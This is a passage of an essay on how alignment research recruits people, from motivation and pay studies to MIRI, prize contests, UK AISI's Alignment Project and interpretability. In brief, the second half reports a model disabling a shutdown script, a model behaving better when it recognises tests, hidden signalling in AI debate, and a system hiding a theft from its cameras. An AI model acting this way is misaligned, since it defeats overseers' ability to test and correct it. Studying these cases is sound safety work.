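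The evidence for the combination is thin, however. In the two workplace studies, the effect only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance. If the true effect is exactly as large as Grant and Berry estimated, a repeat of either study with the same number of people would reach that standard only about half the time.

It is also unclear how the mechanism would work in alignment. When Grant and Berry asked the officers who they were thinking of, 90% mentioned co-workers and civilians, who can tell an officer what would be useful. An alignment researcher can't ask the people who will live with superintelligence. The nearest equivalent may be an engineer at an AI company who would have to use the researcher's method. Taking that engineer's point of view seems to be what Shlegeris admired in Sam Marks.

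### Do two motives work better than one?

Psychologists have long known that rewarding people for an activity can make them enjoy it less. In one experiment, nursery-school children who received awards for drawing became less interested in it and drew duller pictures. Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets*, asked whether something similar happens to adults who have mixed motives for a career.

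Their data covered 10,239 cadets at the American military academy, from the classes of 1997 to 2006 except 2003, and followed some of them for up to 14 years. On arrival, the cadets had given their reasons for coming. Some were internal to military service, such as wanting to be a good officer, and others were instrumental, such as wanting a better-paid career. Cadets with stronger internal motives were more likely to become officers, to stay beyond the compulsory five years and to get early promotion. Instrumental motives weakened all three effects. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *Do you love what you do really* (2014), a commentary for law firms, points out that among cadets with very strong instrumental motives, those who also had strong internal motives were not significantly more likely to become officers than those with hardly any internal motivation.

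A researcher who works partly from duty and partly from curiosity won't necessarily do worse than one who is simply curious, because a motive can be internal even if the work isn't fun. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Success and the single passion* reports Wrzesniewski's view that the internally motivated cadets did not necessarily love the work. *Internal Motivation, Instrumental Motivation, and Eudaimonia* (Schwartz and Wrzesniewski, 2016) defines a motive as internal if it aims at what the activity is for. By that definition, a teacher who wants children to learn has an internal motive whether or not the teacher enjoys the day, while wanting the summer off is an instrumental motive.

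By this definition, wanting AI to be safe is as internal a motive as wanting to know how networks work, while pay, prestige and a better CV are instrumental motives. The cadet study is therefore evidence against doing alignment research for status, but it doesn't show that duty weakens curiosity.

Duty is harder to classify when a person only wants to prevent a catastrophe. Such a person would be delighted if another team or an AI system prevented it. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski say that a keen gardener, by contrast, wants a beautiful garden but would not hire someone else to produce it. By that test, the person who only wants to prevent a catastrophe looks less like a practitioner of alignment research than Slepnev does, even though they care far more about whether the research succeeds.

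The cadet study's obvious weakness is that leaving the army is not the same as doing badly. West Point charges no tuition, and a cadet who came for the degree and a good career has good reason to leave after five years. Early promotion is a better measure of performance. The army's pay structure may also explain why cadets who wanted money had worse results, while scientists who wanted money had more patents. A company can reward scientists for inventing things, which gives those who want money a reason to do good work, but an officer who wants to get rich usually has to quit. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski themselves cite the 2014 meta-analysis as evidence that rewards can improve performance even when people are already interested, and Wrzesniewski doesn't advise employers to take rewards away.

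### What scientists give up to do science

All of these studies compare people who already have the job. The offers people turn down can help show what draws them to a job. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied biologists finishing postdoctoral posts who had several job offers at once. Firms that let their scientists publish offered salaries about 25% lower on average.

Stern had to compare offers made to the same person, because good scientists get better offers of every kind. Suppose a star can earn $100,000 at a secretive firm or $75,000 at one that allows publishing, while a weaker candidate can earn $70,000 or $52,500. The star takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker candidate takes the one that doesn't. A survey of their salaries would show that the scientist who publishes earns more, which could wrongly suggest that scientists give up no salary for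 the freedom to publish. Stern's own result disappeared when the analysis didn't compare offers made to the same person.

A biologist who accepts lower pay may love science, but publications also bring recognition and make it possible to return to a university. Accepting lower pay also doesn't show that someone does better research. People will give up only so much, too. The Transmitter reports that young neuroscientists are leaving research because of rising costs and poor prospects. The base wage for postdocs with US government funding is $61,008, and only about 26% of academic postdocs in the life sciences get faculty jobs. Some of those who leave presumably love the subject as much as those who stay, but have less money to support themselves.

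People choose jobs for more than pay. Sauermann (2017), in *Fire in the Belly?*, used data on more than 10,000 American research and development employees. Startup employees cared less about salary and job security than employees of established firms did, and more about independence and responsibility. They also filed more patents, and their motives, mainly a greater willingness to take risks, explained part of that difference. A startup that copied an established firm's salaries and job guarantees might therefore lose some of the people who made it inventive.

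### Three recruitment drives

The best evidence on who applies comes from experiments in which researchers randomly varied the job offer or advertisement. The jobs were in public services in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia, where employers worried that good pay or prospects would attract the wrong people. None of the experiments involved scientists.

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) studied a Mexican government programme that offered 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others. The higher wage attracted applicants who had higher IQs and were at least as inclined towards public service. People offered the higher wage were also more likely to accept the job, which implies that a 10% rise in pay brings in about 20% more workers. These results are about who applied and accepted, so they don't show whether the better-paid recruits did better work.

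Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied recruitment in Uganda for a new job as a village health promoter with BRAC, a large development organisation. Promising higher earnings attracted 36% more applicants and made it easier to fill posts, but it put off the women who most wanted to help others. Those women tended to stay longer and perform better. In a separate experiment with 6,845 women, Deserranno found that higher pay put them off because women who heard that the job paid well assumed it did less for the community.

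The Zambian experiment is the most informative, because it followed the effects through to patients. In 2010 the Ministry of Health was creating the post of community health assistant. According to the American Economic Association's *Does offering more career advancement attract less motivated workers?*, a ministry official asked the economists whether offering a career would attract "people with less sense of community." The recruitment posters stressed benefits to the community in some districts and the prospect of promotion in others. Everyone hired had the same terms, so any difference in performance came from who had applied.

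The career posters did attract less public-spirited applicants on average, but Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, found that this was true only among the less talented applicants. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the community poster attracts 100 people, who average 8 out of 10 for wanting to help. The career poster attracts the same 100 and 50 more, of whom 40 have poor qualifications and average 5, and 10 have excellent qualifications and average 8. The average for all applicants falls from 8 to 7.2. But if the ministry hires by qualifications, it hires none of the 40 poorly qualified applicants, and its recruits are better qualified and just as keen to help.

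This is roughly what happened in Zambia. In an earlier version of the paper, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2016) reported that assistants from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. More mothers gave birth in clinics, more children had their vaccinations, and the share of underweight children fell by 5 percentage points. The published version puts the fall in child malnutrition at 25%. Such a large effect is easier to believe given how few health workers there were. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, another early version, reports that two new assistants increased a typical community's health staff by 133%.

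The experiments differed in so many ways that nobody can be sure why a better offer did harm in Uganda but not in Zambia or Mexico, but two explanations seem likely. One is what people already knew about the job. The Ugandan women had never heard of it, so they used the pay to guess whether it was charity or business. Most Mexicans already have an idea of what a government job involves, and a higher salary probably doesn't change it.

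The other explanation is that the employers had different amounts of choice. BRAC could not always fill its posts, so when a dedicated woman didn't apply, the likely replacement was a less dedicated one or nobody. Zambia's ministry could hire the best of its applicants. An alignment organisation with a hundred applicants for each post and a good way of telling them apart can probably attract some people who only want the salary without much harm. If it can't tell applicants apart, there is a real danger that it will hire those people. This problem is worse in alignment than in health care, because qualifications are a poor guide to who will have good research judgement.

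Outsiders may also find an alignment team as hard to assess as the Ugandan women found the new job. If an AI company advertises a safety job at a very high salary, people who mainly want to reduce the danger could take the salary as a sign that the work is really product development, as Dai already suspects. Nobody has tested whether high salaries have this effect on them.

*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, compared several ways of improving a local public service in Sierra Leone. Changing how the service recruited workers didn't help. Paying for performance and having the community monitor workers both did, with little sign that they drove out better motives. It seems the same people could do better work in that job when somebody checked it.

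### Measuring the work

All of these studies looked at work with measurable results, such as patent applications, army promotions or a child's weight. Results in alignment research are harder to measure, and researchers don't even agree on whether Chris Olah's work has helped.

This would make it hard to repeat the studies on alignment researchers, even if everyone cooperated. Suppose interest in the problem correlates at 0.3 with the value of a person's research, which is in the middle of the range from the 2014 meta-analysis. With a perfect measure of value, a survey of about 85 researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship. But nobody has such a measure, so the survey would have to use ratings by senior colleagues. If those ratings correlate at 0.5 with the true value, the correlation in the data shrinks to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the survey would need about 350 researchers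 for the same chance, more than half of the field's roughly 600 technical staff.

A larger sample would not correct for biased raters. Habryka and Ngo would rate the same people very differently, and each might favour researchers whose motives they approve of. Grant and Berry worried about the same bias in supervisors, so they gave students a task that strangers could judge, which was to come up with ideas for selling more CDs. Most alignment research could only be judged by people who already have a side in the argument.

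Repeating the recruitment experiments would be much easier. An organisation could write two versions of a job advertisement, show each to a random half of its readers, and know within weeks who had applied. Finding out which applicants were good at the work would still take years.

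## Does the field attract better people by stressing the danger or the problem?

For more than twenty years, some alignment recruiters have told people that humanity is in danger and needs them, while others have offered an interesting problem and mentioned the danger later or hardly at all. Nobody has compared the two appeals by randomising the wording of a job advertisement.

### Asking for devotion

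Around 2003 Yudkowsky published a web page titled "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer". A seed AI is one that can improve its own design, and the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, hoped to build a safe one. Jeff Kaufman quotes the page in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017). Yudkowsky wanted the best programmers in the world, expected few openings for "nongeniuses", and was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". He said he wrote much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away", because the right people would need only a hint.

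The page put off more people than intended. One machine learning researcher told Kaufman that a crank had clearly written it, and thought badly of effective altruism as a result. When the institute advertised for visiting fellows in 2009, several sympathisers replied that the old page had convinced them the institute wanted only geniuses and donors. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant it only for people who wanted to join "the Final Programming Team of the End of the World", and that his colleagues could work with a much wider range of people than he could.

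In its 2009 advertisement, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, the institute asked for capable people who seriously aspired to rationality and were passionate about reducing existential risk. Brilliance at mathematics, a legal background or skill at designing websites was a bonus. Fellows got a room, meals and, if they needed it, a plane ticket, but no pay. The institute had learned that some brilliant people never applied because they doubted that they were good enough, and it appealed to their sense of duty: "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it."

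Fifteen LessWrong readers had spent the previous summer in a house in Santa Clara on these terms. One was a Swedish software developer who gave up five weeks of holiday and then looked for a job nearby, partly to earn money to donate. Another came back as a volunteer to write academic papers. A third, replying to the next year's call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, highly recommended the programme and said it had replaced guesswork about existential risk with real understanding. The programme attracted committed people who were glad they came, but much of their work was writing, organising and building websites, so the programme is weak evidence about whether devotion attracts good researchers.

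By 2012 the institute wanted what Luke Muehlhauser, in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, called "superhero mathematicians". They would have the ability of medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad and also be altruistic, trustworthy and too committed to be lured away by Google or a hedge fund. Muehlhauser suspected that almost nobody alive qualified, so the institute would have to create such people by finding strong mathematicians, teaching them about AI risk and rationality, and keeping the few who became deeply committed. The plan started with mathematicians on the reasoning that mathematical ability is harder to change than commitment.

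Dai objected that a highly rational person would be unsure about morality and about whether AI risk was the best cause. The institute might therefore turn away the best thinkers by insisting on altruism and deep commitment. Other readers asked why the institute cared so much about the Olympiad. A gold medallist wrote that in twenty years nobody had got in touch about a project that needed mathematical talent, but a silver medallist in the equivalent programming contest had heard from companies all through university.

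Warnings about AI also reach people who would like to build it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical to the decision to found the company. A person who learns that a technology could end the world also learns that it would be extraordinarily powerful, and may wrongly conclude that they should build it.

### A novel and a careers service

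Yudkowsky's most popular writing, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, hardly mentions AI. He published its more than 600,000 words online between 2010 and 2015. Harry, whose stepfather is a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. He also believes in "heroic responsibility", the idea that you remain responsible for the outcome even after you have done your part and told the authorities. Readers who liked the book could follow the author's notes to LessWrong and the institute.

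The novel recruits through both motives, because Harry has a duty to save everyone and many puzzles to solve along the way. Near the end, Yudkowsky left Harry surrounded by enemies and gave readers 60 hours to find him a way out, threatening a shorter and sadder ending if they failed. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists run, approved $28,000 to give copies to medallists at mathematics olympiads. One often meets people in the field who came to it through the book, but this doesn't show how many would have come anyway or how many readers it put off.

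80,000 Hours appeals to the danger more calmly. It asks people to treat their career as their main chance to do good, compare problems by how large, neglected and solvable they are, and then consider where they fit. It has long put AI at or near the top of its list of problems. In 2018 it publicised the example of Daniel Ziegler, who had dropped out of a doctorate in machine learning, prepared for about six weeks, and got a job at OpenAI. Ziegler went on to lead an early project on RLHF for language models, so this route produced at least one important contributor, though people who think alignment work has mostly sped up capabilities would count Ziegler's success against it.

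### Workshops and prizes

In 2013 MIRI stopped doing most of its other work to concentrate on mathematics. Muehlhauser gave some of the reasons that October in a discussion with sceptics, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. He said that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and that universities took such problems more seriously. But he wanted these people to think about strategy too, and was inviting workshop participants to join a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which would explain why the mathematics mattered.

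MIRI invited mathematicians and programmers to workshops where they spent about a week on open problems. The November 2012 workshop produced a result about self-reference. A sufficiently rich logical language cannot define truth for its own sentences, but Christiano and others showed that it can assign probabilities to them and describe those probabilities almost exactly. At a later workshop, participants worked on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. The workshops also helped MIRI hire. Nate Soares, a Google engineer, came to one in 2013, joined the staff the next year and was soon running the organisation.

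Soares's case is weak evidence about which appeal works, because he had wanted to save the world since he was a teenager. He already felt a duty, and the workshop gave him a way to act on it and show what he could do. In 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job anyway. His doubt looks more reasonable now, since most progress in AI has come from experiments on neural networks. MIRI has largely given up on solving alignment in time, and since 2024 has put most of its effort into persuading governments and the public to stop advanced AI development.

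Entering a prize contest takes less commitment than attending a workshop, because contestants needn't move, join anything or believe that AI is dangerous. Slepnev helped start an AI Alignment Prize in 2017, which ran for four rounds. A larger contest followed in early 2022, when Christiano's Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for progress on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge.

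In this problem an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A thief, or the system itself, could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may know perfectly well what happened, so people would like to train it to tell them. They can reward correct answers only where they can check them, and in those cases two very different habits earn the same reward:

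| What happened | Answer of a system that reports what it knows | Answer of a system that predicts what people will believe |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there | It's there | It's there |
| A thief took it in full view | It's gone | It's gone |
| A thief took it and left a picture | It's gone | It's there |

Contestants had to propose a way of training the first habit and not the second, and the judges then tried to describe a situation in which the proposal would fail. The judges received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes, but nobody solved the problem. The contest is a good example of how a clear problem can attract people. Anyone can understand the table in a few minutes, someone with no reputation could win money for an idea, and the problem is closely tied to the reason people worry about advanced AI.

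### Why Scott Aaronson went to OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far and set a goal of solving the main technical problems in four years. The announcement mentioned human extinction, but OpenAI pitched the work to recruits as "fundamentally a machine learning problem". It wanted excellent machine learning researchers even if they had never worked on alignment.

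The team's best-known experiment gave such people a version of the problem they could start on at once. People supervising superintelligence would be like a weak teacher with a strong pupil, so the team trained a strong language model on the answers of a much weaker one. The strong model often did better than the weak one. But the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after forming it. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Ten months is too short a time to judge whether OpenAI had attracted the right people, and anyone considering a similar pitch now has a reason to ask whether the company making it will keep its promises.

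Aaronson had joined OpenAI in 2022, before the superalignment team existed, and explained his reasons in unusual detail. He is a complexity theorist, someone who studies how much computation problems require. LessWrong readers had been asking him for years why he worked on quantum computers when AI might destroy the world. In a lecture that November, he said he had never seen what he could usefully do about it, because research needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to show people when they are wrong, and AI safety had seemed to have neither. By 2022 there were language models to experiment on, and OpenAI offered him a year to find out whether complexity theory could help. He admitted he didn't know if it could. He was also interested in the danger, but the following spring he published an essay on why he was not terrified of AI.

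Aaronson had been exposed to the argument about danger for over a decade, but he took up the work only when he could see something to do. He stayed for two years, and his main project was a hidden statistical signal in a language model's text, so that people could tell who or what had written it. A model gives each possible next word a probability *p* and normally picks one at random using those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme uses a secret key and the preceding words to compute a random-looking number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate, then picks the word with the largest *r*^(1/*p*).

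This changes nothing that a reader could notice. The chance that a word's score falls below *x* is *x^p*, and because the probabilities of all the words add up to 1, a given word wins with probability exactly *p*. But someone with the key can notice, because when two words are equally likely, the program picks the one with the larger *r*. The chosen numbers therefore average 2/3, compared with 1/2 in text from another source. Over 100 such choices, chance would shift that average by only about 0.03, so the difference is easy to see.

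Aaronson's watermarking scheme is a lovely piece of mathematics, the kind you might hope to get from a theorist. But it mostly addresses cheating students and propaganda, not AI systems with goals of their own, and rewriting the text removes the signal. OpenAI had a working prototype but had not released it by the time Aaronson left in 2024.

### The Alignment Project

The British government has made the largest attempt so far to recruit researchers by stressing the problems. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, warned at the launch that misaligned systems could escape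 human control, but the project gave researchers a list of problems. The list covered fields including cryptography, complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. The institute said in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrated.

Irving gave the reasoning in a talk that October, which colleagues wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. People had spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches. In theoretical computer science, a single idea has sometimes made an apparently hopeless problem easy. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate in secret, grew out of noticing that some calculations are easy to do and hard to undo. A newcomer might find such an idea for alignment. Since researchers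 "are motivated by well-posed problems", Irving wanted people in the field to state problems in the language of each discipline.

UK AISI's call for alignment research projects drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that reviewers shortlisted 101 and chose 60. OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined the coalition by then, and the government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the total funding at £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

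Some of the winners are the outsiders Irving had in mind. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. AI raises a question for them that a human workforce doesn't, because a designer can decide what an AI system remembers and forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method borrowed from physics. Ordinary methods produce good models, but nobody can predict which of the many possible solutions they will reach. The new method's solutions should follow a known probability distribution. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, Canada, announced grants for two of its researchers, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang.

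Not every winner was an outsider, though. One was LawZero, which is developing an AI system with as little agency as possible. It belongs to Yoshua Bengio, who was already one of the most famous people warning about AI and who also advises the project. UK AISI publishes the advisers' reasons, which vary widely. Bengio speaks of a responsibility to keep powerful systems under control. The cognitive scientist Sydney Levine says the work could help people "better understand ourselves and each other". Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, likes the prospect of provable guarantees.

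The number of applications shows that many academics will write an alignment proposal when somebody explains the problem and offers up to £1 million. We can't tell from it how much the problem attracted them and how much the money did, because professors apply for grants all the time. A better test would be how many of the 60 teams are still working on alignment after the grants run out.

The first papers are only now appearing. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which lists the project among its funders, came out in September and concerns attempts to improve a model's values midway through training. Bergemann and colleagues have a paper on how to get honesty and obedience from AI systems with unknown preferences and abilities. The institute had promised another round in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme this year is unlikely.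 Irving, who has left and co-founded the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours that the project had been a bet on building up the field and that Resolution is "pivoting more to the machines".

### Which arguments persuade AI researchers?

These campaigns differ in money, date, audience and message, so we can learn little about the effect of the message by comparing them. A few studies have examined that effect more directly. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoc at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had papers at two leading machine learning conferences. Gates asked what they thought about the future of AI and then presented two arguments. One was that people will struggle to give a highly capable system exactly the goals they intend. The other was that a system with almost any goal, such as an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, has a reason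 to avoid being switched off.

The researchers split fairly evenly over both arguments. Many who disagreed expected engineers to solve such problems during normal development or catch them in testing. When Gates contacted them again five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those are high figures for one conversation, though people may exaggerate to please a friendly interviewer, and there was no comparison group. The difference between the two figures matters more for recruitment, because most of the people whose beliefs changed went on with the work they were already doing, as Aaronson had.

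Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 machine learning researchers to read and rate introductions to AI safety. The readers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field, and liked Steinhardt's best. They liked the more philosophical pieces least, including a long and careful argument by Joe Carlsmith that AI systems might seek power. With only 28 readers, we can't tell whether they minded the philosophy, the length or the lack of a familiar name, and people who like an essay won't necessarily change jobs because of it.

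The 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that many still don't know the basic arguments. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the field's name for Gates's second argument. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may read about them.

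This evidence favours telling researchers about the danger briefly and then giving them something to work on. But it comes from experienced researchers, who would have to leave their current subject and can judge a technical problem for themselves. For students who have not yet chosen a subject, the danger may be the reason they learn machine learning at all. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* probably did more for the field among teenagers than any list of open problems could have.

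### Can money and good problems buy good alignment research?

Yudkowsky thinks that recruiting outsiders in this way will mostly fail. In "AGI Ruin", his June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he argued that nobody can pay famous geniuses $5 million each and expect great alignment work. They became famous in fields where people quickly learn whether an answer is right, and they may be much worse without that feedback. They also chose fields where their talent would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it elsewhere. They don't know where the real difficulties are, and their funders can't tell good work from bad.

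Yudkowsky made an exception for very talented people who are still young, have done the reading and are "genuinely interested". He would also rather see funders promise large rewards for good work, to be paid once it is done, than pay people who look promising. Such rewards spare funders from predicting who will succeed, but funders must still recognise success, which he had just said they can't do.

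Ngo agrees that talent is scarcer than money and that money can't buy it, and he argues that persuasion often fails too. The AI safety community convinced several of the world's most influential AI researchers that the danger was real, but in his view most of them still don't think clearly about it. His example is Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, because he finds it hard to imagine a coherent strategy behind it. This weakens the case for recruiting people by stressing the danger, as well as by offering large salaries. It also fits Ngo's older view that good researchers come because a problem fascinates them, although fascination doesn't guarantee clear thinking about strategy either.

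Both arguments explain why a celebrated newcomer is likely to fail, but a funder needs to know how likely it is that at least one of sixty newcomers will succeed. If each had a 2% chance of an important idea and their chances were independent, that probability would be about 70% (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). Yudkowsky would presumably say that 2% is far too high, and at 0.1% each the probability falls to about 6%. Even if one of the sixty did have an important idea, someone would still have to notice which one.

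### What a well-posed problem leaves out

Making a problem clear enough for an outsider can also remove the part that made it hard, as in Irving's own research on debate, where two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who wins. Suppose one gives a false argument of 1,000 steps. The judge can't check them all, but the opponent can point to the bad step, so the judge needs to check only that one. In 2018 Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, a form theorists can work on, and showed that a judge with limited powers could in principle settle extremely hard questions.

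The theory assumed debaters of unlimited ability, who can always find the bad step. Beth Barnes then ran debates at OpenAI between people arguing about physics problems. Irving told 80,000 Hours that one winning strategy was to give an argument so long and muddled that neither side knew where it went wrong. An honest opponent who says "there's a mistake somewhere" sounds weak, and one who has to guess which of 1,000 steps is wrong has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. Superintelligent debaters would have limits too, so the theory had left out one of the main difficulties.

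Theorists have since worked on a version of debate that deals with this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarizes this work as showing that an honest debater can beat a dishonest one with similar computing power if certain stability assumptions hold. The paper then adds that a debater can follow the rules and tell the truth while using the transcript to pass on information it shouldn't. So the worry is justified, since each clear version of the problem left out something important. But researchers also found what was missing, partly because the earlier version was precise enough to test. In the talk, Irving asked people to state what each formal version captures and what it misses.

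How much the missing part matters depends on what alignment is like. Irving described two possible worlds and doesn't know which one we live in. In "Basinland", a system that starts out close enough to good behaviour tends to move closer, so researchers can combine several imperfect methods. In "Adversaria", a clever system finds every gap, and a partial solution may do harm by making people feel safe. A theorist who solves half the problem and stops there has helped in Basinland but perhaps made things worse in Adversaria.

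AI is also changing which skills recruiters need to look for. As machines take over the well-defined problems, Irving expects people to spend more time finding the right definitions, and he promises theorists a "very fun environment" for doing so. He is still appealing to interest, but the work requires a different skill. An Olympiad medal shows that someone can solve problems set by others, but it is much weaker evidence that they can formulate good ones.

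Irving's best answer to the charge that such people will keep the neat part and drop the hard part is that their own fields value proofs that a method cannot work. Some of the most famous results in complexity theory prove that whole families of methods cannot settle its central question, P versus NP. A theorist trained in that tradition can build a reputation by showing that a popular approach to alignment won't work, and can want to do this without being frightened of AI.

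## Do researchers' tastes decide which problems get studied?

People keep their tastes when they move into alignment. Researchers usually explain what a neural network does on one kind of input. In December 2025, a mathematician replied to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) by asking whether they could explain every kind separately and still have no explanation of the whole. The mathematician, who knew more algebra than analysis, was approaching the question with sheaves, an algebraic tool for working out how local information fits together. It's a good question, but a statistician would probably have asked a different one.

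One person's taste does little harm, but a whole field can drift toward the problems its researchers like to work on. Newcomers want a project that is fun, gives results within months and can lead to a paper. Those who publish are more likely to get a job, and later they teach their own students the methods they know. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe three projects they supervised at MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. All three involved examining or adjusting the insides of a language model, the mentors' speciality. Funders then receive most of their applications on the topics with the most trained people, so even a funder with no favourites will mostly support those topics.

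Suppose two topics matter equally, but a year's work leads to a paper 60% of the time in the easier one and 20% in the harder one, and people without a paper leave. Of 100 newcomers who split evenly, 30 remain in the easier topic and 10 in the harder one. If these 40 people train the next 100, and everyone takes up their mentor's topic, 75 start in the easier topic and 25 in the harder one, and 45 and 5 remain. In the third round, 90 and 10 start, and 54 and 2 remain. The ratio reaches 27 to 1 although nobody prefers the easier topic or thinks it more important. A preference for the easier topic would speed this up, while crowding would slow it down, because the easy results run out and ambitious people look for a topic with fewer rivals.

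### How much of the field is interpretability?

People who think researchers' tastes decide which alignment problems get studied usually point to mechanistic interpretability. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* described it as probably the "most broadly respected direction in the field". Wiblin, introducing a 2025 podcast interview with Neel Nanda, says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

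If "hundreds" means 200, and all of them were in the 2025 headcount of about 600 technical staff, a third of the field works on interpretability. But that headcount missed many academics, and interpretability is popular at universities, so the true share could be well above or below a third. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has the impression that most interpretability researchers favour curiosity-driven basic science. When critics asked whether too many people were trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, the team found it "pretty hard to tell".

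### How interpretability changed course

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie already thought in 2023 that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* rejected most of the reasons people gave for expecting the subject to make AI safer, starting with a long list compiled by Nanda, who was among those who gave feedback on the piece. Segerie doubted that looking inside a network would expose a deceptive system when cheaper methods could not, but admitted overstating some claims to get readers to argue about precise points.

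By 2025 Nanda had given up on the most ambitious version of the project too. The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to separate the overlapping concepts in another network's activity by rewriting that activity as a short list of concepts from a very long dictionary. The team judged its autoencoders by how short the list could be while still letting them rebuild the original activity accurately. The autoencoders improved on this measure, but the team didn't find out how much the improvement mattered, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before the concepts became useful.

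The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on a practical task. They had predicted that a classifier built on the autoencoders' concepts would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders did help people find things they weren't looking for, such as a signal in a language model for whether it can recall facts about the person or place in a question. The team concluded that the technique was useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field had put into it.

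The DeepMind team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. When the company ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the network's activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction itself might have made the model behave worse, but the DeepMind team doubts it. Despite all the work on autoencoders, the best direction came from comparing the network's activity on a single pair of prompts.

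Nanda, Engels and colleagues now advise researchers to start from a goal that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that would show progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. They see a strong bias in their field, and in themselves, towards exciting, fancy techniques. To find out why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they just read its written reasoning. The model had been told to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't do both. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Analysing the network's internals would have been more fun to write up, but much more work.

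The team calls curiosity "a double-edged sword". A curious researcher gets about two weeks to explore, and then has to find an objective test of what they have learned, even if it is only a prediction about what an experiment will show. The team expects curiosity-driven basic science to be more common than its value warrants, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. That would mean taste affects what people study, but it is only the team's impression.

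The Anthropic example fits this advice less well than it seems to. Nanda, Engels and colleagues themselves say the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Lindsey's team of five usually explored a vague question until it found something, and looked for a practical test only at the end. In another project, researchers spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the network that seemed to correspond to a chatbot's usual persona. The DeepMind team thinks this approach works for people who have excellent judgement and are among the first to examine new models, but doesn't expect most readers to be in that position.

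One reader objected, much as Ngo had, that Newton and Darwin might never have developed their theories if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. The team accepts that undirected exploration may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but its members disagree about how much of it the field needs.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied to the change of course four days later. Gao still wants to understand networks fully, and compares the simpler methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values, which gives incomplete and sometimes misleading information. A proper debugger immediately shows programmers how many of their assumptions were wrong. Full understanding should also stay useful for longer, because people who know why a safety method works have some chance of seeing when a new kind of AI will break it.

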